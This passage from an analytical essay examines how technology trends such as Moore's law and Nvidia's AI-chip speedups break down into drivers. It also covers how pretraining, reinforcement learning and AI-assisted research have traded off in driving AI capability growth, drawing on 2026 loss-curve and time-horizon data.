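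A single data point can also change the story about drivers. In Moore's 1975 breakdown, cleverness was whatever remained after larger chips and finer lines, so it absorbed any error in the total of about 64,000 components. Tuomi pointed out that the newest chip in Moore's data stored 16,384 bits, and that the chart placed it at about 32,000 components. With 32,000, cleverness contributed a factor of 50 instead of 100. With one component per bit, it contributed about 26, and finer lines become the largest driver. (The people who assemble tasks for measuring AI time horizons have a comparable freedom.)

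### Large errors on a log plot

Intel's record from 1971 to 2000 covers about 14 doublings. On a logarithmic chart ten centimetres high, each doubling takes up seven millimetres. The Pentium II of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors, while the trend of doubling every two years predicted 18 million. Its point would be about nine millimetres below the trend line. Most readers would see a dot slightly out of place, but the chip was 59% short of the prediction, or more than two and a half years late.

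Statistical measures of fit can be just as forgiving. Mollick found that an exponential curve accounted for 97% of the variation in the speed of Intel's microprocessors, which sounds like strong support for a constant doubling time. But take a trend whose doubling time lengthens smoothly from one year to two over twenty years:

$$\log_2 y = t - \frac{t^2}{80}$$

A straight line through its log plot accounts for 99.3% of the variation and is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.8. If the slowdown continues for another ten years, the line will be too high by a factor of 24. The fit is good because nearly all the variation comes from the large overall rise, which any rising line captures. Comparing the slopes of the two halves is a better check, and here they differ by a factor of 1.4.

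### How surprising is an accident?

Suppose six tenfold drivers, enough for forty years of doubling every two years, arrive on random dates that have nothing to do with one another. For a fairly even line, one driver should fall in each sixth of the period. The chance of this is

$$\frac{6!}{6^6} = \frac{720}{46{,}656} \approx 1.5\%.$$

If two drivers arrive at random times, the chance that one falls in each half of the period is 50%. For three drivers and three thirds it is 22%, and for four drivers and four quarters it is 9%. A short trend that rests on two or three large drivers will therefore often look regular by accident. Six drivers spaced this evenly would be surprising, but not if people had searched through many trends first. Out of 100 such trends, one or two would pass the test by chance, and people would call those laws.

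A trend produced by many small drivers can look straight without a coincidence. If six random drivers produce the whole rise, there is a 69% chance that growth in one half of the period is at least twice as fast as in the other. If 100 drivers produce it, each a gain of about 15%, the chance is less than one in a thousand, in line with the 1/√n rule. This still assumes that drivers keep arriving at the same average rate, which coincidence can't explain.

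The six waves that Burg and Ausubel fitted to chip density from 1959 to 2013 pass this test. If the period is divided into six nine-year spans, each span contains the midpoint of one wave. However, their method favoured even spacing from the start.

Mollick's history contains a better example of luck. Around 1980, most American chipmakers were late with the 64-kilobit memory chip because they were trying to include improvements meant for the next generation. Japanese companies upgraded their 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier, so the new generation arrived on time. They could compete because they had just finished a four-year research programme, for which Japan's government paid about a quarter of a billion dollars. The government wanted a stronger national industry, and the programme's effect on the trend was incidental.

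The timing of Japan's entry may have been a coincidence, but Mollick argues that its effect lasted. Firms in different countries tended to choose different methods, so one technical problem was less likely to delay all of them. Any group that fell behind would also lose sales to the others. Both effects could make the trend more reliable.

### Choosing the test before the result

Selection and rewording can do much less to make trends look straight if someone fixes the measure, the dates and the list of trends before seeing the outcome. Farmer and Lafond imitated this with old data. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the previous six years of costs for each. They started from every possible year, so they could not pick a flattering starting date.

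Their errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the rate their model predicted, so the past trends were useful for forecasting. However, the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if each year's shock were independent of the last. Costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though the evidence for this appears only in forecasts beyond 11 years. The true record of extrapolation is probably somewhat worse, because they had already removed the 13 technologies that failed to improve.

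We could test the survivorship argument directly with a list of current trends, including obscure ones. If all trends are equally durable, those with fifty-year records should break as often as those with ten-year records. If durability varies as in the earlier example, about one in three of the ten-year trends should break in the next decade, but only about one in seven of the fifty-year trends.

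To tell coincidence from self-correction, we should look at what happens after a trend falls behind. Faster growth should follow if a shortfall attracts more money and effort, whereas a slow period doesn't affect the next one if the drivers are independent. Intel's transistor counts did catch up after the slow Pentium years, but mainly because Intel moved existing memory onto the processor. In Farmer and Lafond's data, slow years tended to be followed by more slow years, although most of their technologies were chemicals and the tendency was weak for transistors.

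## How much of AI chips' progress cannot be repeated?

Nvidia's chips supply about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, has broken their progress down by source, much as Moore did for memory chips in 1975, so we don't have to infer the drivers from bends in a curve. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) showed that a single chip had become a thousand times faster in about ten years, a trend known as "Huang's law" after Nvidia's chief executive (Merritt, *Heeding Huang's Law*). Most of this increase came from one-time gains, improvements that raise speed once and can't be repeated by the same means.

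### A thousandfold gain and its sources

The chips are GPUs, processors that Nvidia first designed for graphics. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the chart to the B200.

| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | New source of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | – |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | – |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 16-bit numbers |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | Matrix instructions |
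| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | 8-bit matrix instructions |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | Sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 8-bit floating-point numbers |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 4-bit numbers, two pieces of silicon |

Speed rose 1.7-fold in the first three years and then 18-fold in the next two. Since 2017 it has doubled about once a year, with a new technique every year or two. These techniques are a clearer case of succession than the waves that Burg and Ausubel fitted to chip density, because each one appears in the specifications of a product with a known release date.

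Dally's factors multiply to roughly the right totals.

| Source | Gain, 2012–2022 | Gain, 2012–2024 | Doublings by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Amount of silicon | – | 2 | 1.0 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 12.2 |
| Increase on the chart | 1,015 | 5,076 | 12.3 |

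From the H100 to the B200, speed rose fivefold. Using numbers with fewer bits accounts for a factor of 2, a second piece of silicon for another 2, and the manufacturing process for 1.2. The process, the only one of these that Moore's law covers, supplied about an eighth of the doublings.

The list omits the increase in power. Dally puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, so the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. Doubling the silicon accounts for a factor of two. The rest must come from running about twice as much power through each piece of silicon, and some of the speed that Dally credits to better design probably came from that extra power.

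### Fewer bits per number

A number format is a rule for writing a number in a fixed number of bits. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, some store the digits, and the rest store the exponent, which sets the size. A common 16-bit format has 5 exponent bits and 10 digit bits. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has 2 exponent bits and 1 digit bit, so it can represent only 15 values, from −6 to 6.

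The 15 values available to a 4-bit number in NVFP4 would be far too coarse alone, so every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor that stretches those values to fit the group. This raises storage to 4.5 bits per number. Designers can also choose a scale that cuts off a few extreme values and leaves finer steps for the rest.

Halving the bits in each number halves the data a chip has to store and move. It reduces the work of multiplication even more, because the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. In Dally's figures for an older process, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, about a sixteenth. The energy for addition falls only from 0.1 to 0.03 picojoules. A chip has to do both and move the data, so its speed roughly doubles with each halving. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second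 at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 and 1,248 trillion at 4, according to Dally's 2022 slides for ACM.

By that rule, going from 32 bits to 4 would give a factor of 8, but Dally attributes a factor of 32 to number formats. The difference is probably due to designers giving more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, found the H100 about 30 times as fast at 8 bits as at 32, but cautioned that the smaller format was not the only reason. Any split between gains from number formats and gains from the rest of the design is therefore rough.

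Only two halvings remain after 4 bits, to 2 bits and then to 1. At one doubling a year, they would continue the trend for two years. They would also save less data than the earlier halvings. If every 16 numbers still need an 8-bit scale factor, storage per number would fall from 4.5 bits to 1.5, a factor of 3 instead of 4.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says there is "little or no room to shrink further". Dally was more hopeful in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), expecting chips to go well below 4 bits and noting that coding schemes can average less than one bit per symbol. Such schemes mainly reduce the amount of data stored and moved, since a chip generally has to unpack the numbers before multiplying them. Dally conceded that "some of the easy things have been mined".

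### Does training still work at 4 bits?

Running a finished model at 4 bits reduces its accuracy only slightly. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of one Nvidia model on 13 benchmarks. The 4-bit version scored 0.15 percentage points lower on average, and its largest drop on any benchmark was 2.4 points.

Training is more delicate, because rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gave the first public evidence that 4-bit training works at that length. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and its results stayed close to those of an 8-bit run.

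Nvidia then used the method to train a much larger model. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), its engineers copied the model at three points in training, switched the copies to 16 bits and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss, its error in predicting text, was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. But the copies had been trained at 4 bits until the switch, so the test can't show how well a model trained entirely at 16 bits would have done.

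Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, made that fuller comparison on smaller models. After a trillion tokens, their best 4-bit method left a gap of about 0.8% for a 30-billion-parameter model and 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both models kept the last 15% of their layers at 16 bits. With every layer of the smaller model at 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

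Those exceptions are expensive. Suppose every layer does the same amount of work and 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit. Keeping 15% of the layers at 16 bits then limits the overall speedup to

$$\frac{1}{0.85/4 + 0.15} \approx 2.8.$$

*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem gets worse with scale. In the paper's model of training, part of the rounding error remains no matter how much data or how many parameters developers add. A bigger training budget reduces the other errors, so this one matters more and the best number of bits goes up. If that holds, the largest training runs would be the last to move below 4 bits. But this is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the study had only 0.9 billion parameters.

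Most of the evidence below 4 bits comes from small models. *Linger and Lose* (2026) tested models whose weights (the numbers a model learns) could take only three values. The larger ones learned facts and then lost most of them before training ended. The cause was the schedule for the size of the training steps, so a better schedule might fix it. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites an earlier finding that low-bit models perform better if developers use about 90% of the training budget at full precision before switching. Low-bit numbers would then save a lot when people use the model but little in training it.

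### Matrix instructions and sparsity

A processor has to fetch and decode each instruction and collect its inputs before it can calculate anything. On Dally's figures, this overhead takes about 30 picojoules, while one multiplication and one addition together take 1.5. Overhead therefore used about 95% of the energy for such a step in 2012.

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, so Nvidia built units called tensor cores that multiply whole small matrices at once. One V100 instruction multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the result to a third, so the overhead of a single instruction covers 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

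| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Energy for overhead | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
| Four of each | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| 4×4 matrices, 16-bit | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |
| Matrices, 8-bit integers | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 16% |

(Dally's own percentages are 2,000, 500, 22 and 16, because the first two compare overhead with the arithmetic alone and the last two compare it with the total.) The energy per operation fell from about 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, which is close to the 12.5 on Dally's list.

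The saving from cutting instruction overhead can't be repeated. Dally put that overhead at about 11% of the energy used by current GPUs, so removing all of it would make them only about 12% more efficient. Designers may have to work to keep it that low, since instructions take a larger share of the total as arithmetic uses less energy.

Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can prune them by setting them to exactly zero, then retrain the rest to compensate. Dally spent years on chips that tried to skip zeros wherever they fell, but the irregular pattern took too much overhead to manage. A fixed pattern worked, in which at most two of every four weights are non-zero. The A100 and its successors can run such a network at twice the speed. The speedup applies only to models pruned this way, and Epoch AI leaves it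 out of its speed trends. Another doubling would require pruning three of every four weights.

### When a chip waits for data

A chip reaches its peak speed in operations per second only if its memory can supply numbers fast enough. In Dally's energy table, reading 32 bits from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times as much as multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers. Nearly all of the 640 picojoules goes into moving the data. To shorten the distance data travels, manufacturers stack memory chips and put the stacks beside the processor in the same package. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that from 2010 to 2023 memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, doubled only every 4.1 years, compared with every 2.3 years for arithmetic speed.

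A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight the model uses. Take a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, or 70 gigabytes, on an H100. The chip reads 3.4 terabytes per second and does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity:

$$t_{\text{memory}} = \frac{70 \times 10^{9}}{3.4 \times 10^{12}} \approx 21 \text{ ms}, \qquad t_{\text{arithmetic}} = \frac{2 \times 70 \times 10^{9}}{2 \times 10^{15}} = 0.07 \text{ ms}.$$

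The 2 is there because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. Serving a single user, the chip calculates for about 0.3% of the time and waits for the rest. It can serve many users at once with the same reading of the weights, and the two times become equal at about 294 users. (This ignores the separate record of each conversation, which users can't share.)

| Chip | 8-bit speed without sparsity (trillion/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Users needed to keep the arithmetic busy |
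|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 2,000 | 3.4 | 294 |
| B200 | 5,000 | 8.0 | 313 |

Moving from 8 bits to 4 would not change the last column, because it doubles arithmetic speed and halves the data for each weight. Lower precision has eased both limits at once, which few other improvements do.

Memory bandwidth grew almost as fast as arithmetic speed between the H100 and the B200. The venture capital firm Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* puts the bandwidth of Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, at 11 times the A100's, or about 22 terabytes per second. If so, bandwidth per chip has doubled about every 1.7 years since 2020, far faster than before. This looks like the response to a bottleneck that Rosenberg described, and the industry is paying for it. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late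 2025.

When a model runs on many chips, its speed rises less than proportionally with bandwidth, because the chips also have to wait for each other. Epoch AI estimated that the speed of generating text rises only with the cube root of bandwidth, so doubling bandwidth makes it about 26% faster.

### What the measured trends show

Epoch AI's figures grow more slowly than Dally's chart, and they differ from one another.

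| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed per chip | 2010–2023 | 2.3 years |
| Speed per chip for AI work | since 2015 | 1.5 years |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | recent generations | 2.7 years |
| Performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.7 years |
| Total computing power of chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 9 months |

The 32-bit trend roughly indicates how fast chips would have improved without smaller number formats, tensor cores or sparsity. At that rate, they would have become about 37 times as fast in twelve years, instead of the actual 5,000 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair because designers of AI chips had little reason to improve 32-bit speed.

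To measure performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits it uses for each value, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its bits shows no improvement. Performance per dollar still grew by 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, so using fewer bits can't explain most of that growth.

However, the record is short. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the B200's generation. The 49% estimate therefore reflects a single jump, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

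Dally's line would almost certainly bend without its one-time gains. The manufacturing process alone gave a factor of 3 in twelve years, a doubling every 7.6 years. If designers could still halve the number of bits twice, get one more doubling from sparsity and gain the last 12% from overhead, the combined improvement would be a factor of 9. This is close to the tenfold improvement Dally forecast in 2024 from number formats, sparsity and data movement. With the process improving at its old rate, these gains would sustain yearly doubling for about three and a half years after the B200, until 2028.

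### What could take over

More silicon is the easiest substitute. By Wing's figures, Rubin's low-precision speed is at least 56 times the A100's. If that includes one halving of the bits per number, as seems likely, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the B200 with numbers of the same size. So the trend can continue for a generation without smaller numbers. But two pieces of silicon in one package cost about twice as much as one and use about twice the power, so adding silicon to each package raises speed per chip more than speed per dollar. Adding silicon also helped keep the transistor count on its trend.

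Networking extends this beyond the package. Nvidia sells a cabinet that links 72 B200-generation GPUs closely enough to share one model. Its switches add up results as they pass through, which halves the traffic for some operations. Dally estimates that using many chips in parallel has multiplied training computation by 2,000 since 2012, on top of a factor of 5,000 from improvements in each chip. Better links also make each chip more useful without changing its peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

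Specialising chips offers smaller gains than it once did. With instruction overhead at 11%, eliminating instructions would give a chip little advantage over a GPU. In an experimental Nvidia accelerator, arithmetic took 47% of the energy, so even if arithmetic used no energy, the chip would be only 1.9 times as efficient. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a successor to the B200. But much of that difference may be Nvidia's profit, because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300.

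Software can raise the share of a chip's peak speed that developers use. In the six months after the H100's first benchmark results, Nvidia's programmers made it 2.5 to 3 times as fast on the same tests. That share cannot exceed 100%, and Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that it was already 20% to 70% for training.

The remaining input is spending. Total computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026)). If performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, spending must have grown about 1.7-fold. If growth in performance per dollar fell to 22% a year, half the present slope on a log plot, buyers would have to double their spending every year to keep total computing power growing at the same rate.

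## Which drivers have carried AI progress, and did they take turns?

Chips are only one input to AI. Developers also decide how much computing power to use for each model, and they improve their data and methods to get more from the same computing power. A language model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining, and developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. They can also let the finished model work longer on each answer. AI systems now do part of the research too.

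### How fast each driver has grown

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, used to be the obvious driver of AI progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was growing four- to fivefold a year for leading models. By outside estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so at that rate a leading model of spring 2026 would have taken more than 10²⁷. But Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models took less than five times GPT-4's estimated total, three years after its release. Other companies may have used more, and these figures exclude computing power used for experiments.

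Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. Researchers measure this progress by how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, which means the computing power needed halves every 4.6 months.

"Algorithmic" is a slightly misleading name, because much of the gain comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or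 1.9-fold a year. This is far below sixfold a year, but their largest models used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and the test left out reinforcement learning and anything companies keep secret.

Developers publish much less about reinforcement learning and inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, give some idea of the returns. With 100 times the inference compute, o1's score on a mathematics competition rose from roughly 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score about half as much as the same increase in inference compute did, so matching that rise would take about 10,000 times the training compute.

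Those are poor returns, but reinforcement learning started from a very low base. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can do 50 times as much of it by increasing the whole budget by half. Once it takes up most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Such a driver produces an S-curve even if the method remains equally effective.

AI's help with research is the newest driver and the hardest to measure. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI tools made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. Overall progress speeds up less, because engineers still have to wait for experiments to run.

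### The same loss with a higher score

The best evidence that one driver took over from another comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

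$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their best models. An exception is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, which reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

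Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Anyone who tracked only pretraining would have concluded that AI had stalled.

Kaplan replied two weeks later by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and compared both companies' losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table shows the values from Kaplan's charts, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

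| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Each company uses its own test text and units, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's.)

This is close to a controlled experiment. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed but the score rose by 22 points, more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. The three Claude models gained about 10 points in eight months with no change in loss, so their improvement came after pretraining.

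Pretraining, the older driver, still produced gains in GPT-4.5. OpenAI made a larger model and cut the loss by 0.028, and its score was 10 points above GPT-4o's but 12 below o3's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the release was widely seen as disappointing, at a time when headlines were calling scaling dead. An extra dollar apparently bought more progress in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, so spending shifted toward reinforcement learning, which is ordinary input substitution.

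Kaplan had a motive for choosing these examples. Pachocki had proposed that companies use loss to set shared limits on AI development, and Kaplan was arguing that loss alone would be a bad basis for those limits. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him describing loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Still, the OpenAI losses are OpenAI's own figures, and Kaplan's motive doesn't explain a gap of 22 points.

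It is unclear which driver took over, because reasoning models had more reinforcement learning and also used more inference compute. Comparing models at equal loss can't separate the two effects. The two drivers probably depend on each other, since a model has to learn to use extra thinking time before that time is worth the extra compute.

### Pretraining comes back

The loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, excluding one unreleased model. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits give a ratio between 4 and 10. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and the unreleased model had a loss of 0.732.

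One explanation is that a stalled driver delivered its delayed gains all at once, without AI research in general speeding up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation fits the dates well, and it also fits Anthropic's smoother curve. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, stayed there until February 2025, and reached 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. Its progress accelerated somewhat, but by much less than a factor of seven.

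Measurement error could also have produced part of the bend. OpenAI's test sample is small, and the company changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that for open models, whose weights anyone can download, it made little difference whether the test text was code or web pages. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't eliminate it.

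The capability indexes did not bend along with OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers tentatively suggest a reason: models differ in how well they use many output tokens, as well as in loss, and getting better at using them can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays the same. On this explanation, OpenAI's models may have improved mostly at using tokens until 2025 and mostly in loss in 2026.

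If so, one driver slowed, another sped up at about the same time, and the index kept its slope, which is the closest thing in AI to the pattern the succession account describes. But I wouldn't put much weight on it yet. Nobody knows how many index points a given drop in loss adds, and the number may differ at a loss of 0.9 and at 0.75. The full benefit of better pretraining may also arrive late, because developers need time to work out the best reinforcement learning for a new model.

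Ivanov also tried to measure how much each stage contributed. The data were 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and the method was to predict each model's index score from its pretraining loss and its release date:

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{date}$$

The coefficient $c$, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. By subtraction, the other half came with lower loss. Both drivers contributed throughout the period. Ivanov is unsure whether the split also holds for closed frontier models, where pretraining and reinforcement learning seem to have come in larger, more separate bursts.

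### The line got steeper

In AI, the new driver more than made up for the one that faded. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change in slope on four measures:

1. the Epoch Capabilities Index,
2. the logarithm of METR's time horizon,
3. an index of mathematics benchmarks,
4. an index based on WeirdML, a coding benchmark.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a single straight line. Others were a line with one bend, two separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and several curves that steepen continuously, including one that reaches infinity on a definite date. Because a flexible curve can fit any past data, Epoch AI tested how well each one predicted new data. It fitted the curve to the early data, checked its forecasts for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

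Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted the first three measures best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while other models gained 6. Some steepening curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the data can't rule out gradual acceleration, but a single straight line was clearly worse.

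WeirdML was the exception, and one straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem there and can't use outside tools, which is not the sort of work developers had been training them for. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. The faster progress may therefore be much weaker in work that is hard to grade. (WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a bend.)

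It is clearer that progress accelerated than when it did. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 using its own index, which grew 90% faster afterwards, and to October 2024 using the time horizon, which grew 40% faster. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, so they couldn't have started the acceleration if the April date were exact. But with so few data points, an error of five months wouldn't be surprising.

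METR's own estimates of the doubling time show the same change.

| When METR published it | Doubling time of the time horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The table makes the acceleration look more continuous than it probably was. The first estimate averages six years, most of them before reasoning models, while the later ones describe recent models. The tasks also changed. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so the January version added longer ones, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 3.6-month figure, again used new and harder tasks.

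Comparing two endpoints gives a rough check that doesn't rely on the fitted slopes. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models of November 2026 reached up to 27 hours. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours. The task sets differ, but that would have to account for a nearly fourfold difference in the measured horizon for the original pace to have held.

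Drivers did take turns in AI, at least in part. Pretraining slowed at OpenAI, reinforcement learning and inference compute took over, and pretraining later came back. The doubling time shortened during this shift. A forecaster who extended the 2019–2024 trend would have correctly predicted continued progress but underestimated its level by a factor of about four within two years. The difference between the last two estimates in the table is too small to show whether the trend is still getting steeper.

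### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The strongest claim of a further acceleration concerns a single company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access to internal data and staff to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

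Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published chart and found that the data also fit a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos model, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That slope increase is within METR's interval, but a jump from a bigger model is a one-time gain.

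The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI agents' help with research caused Anthropic's recent speed-up. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much with research, and observers generally credited reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024 but did so by about the same factor in late 2025, so it may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning a year later. The frontier as a whole has not sped up twice, because the lead passed from one company to the other.

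This argument is strong because it needs only one cause for two similar events, and because Epoch AI's estimate of the frontier's slope has risen only modestly, from 14 to the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites. But Kaplan's figures show that by February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained 7.6 points with no change in loss, so reinforcement learning was already producing gains at Anthropic well before the acceleration, though perhaps not yet on a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, allows for both causes and thinks some of the speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier rather than from more research effort.

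Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but thinks that METR gave it too much credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a standard production function:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

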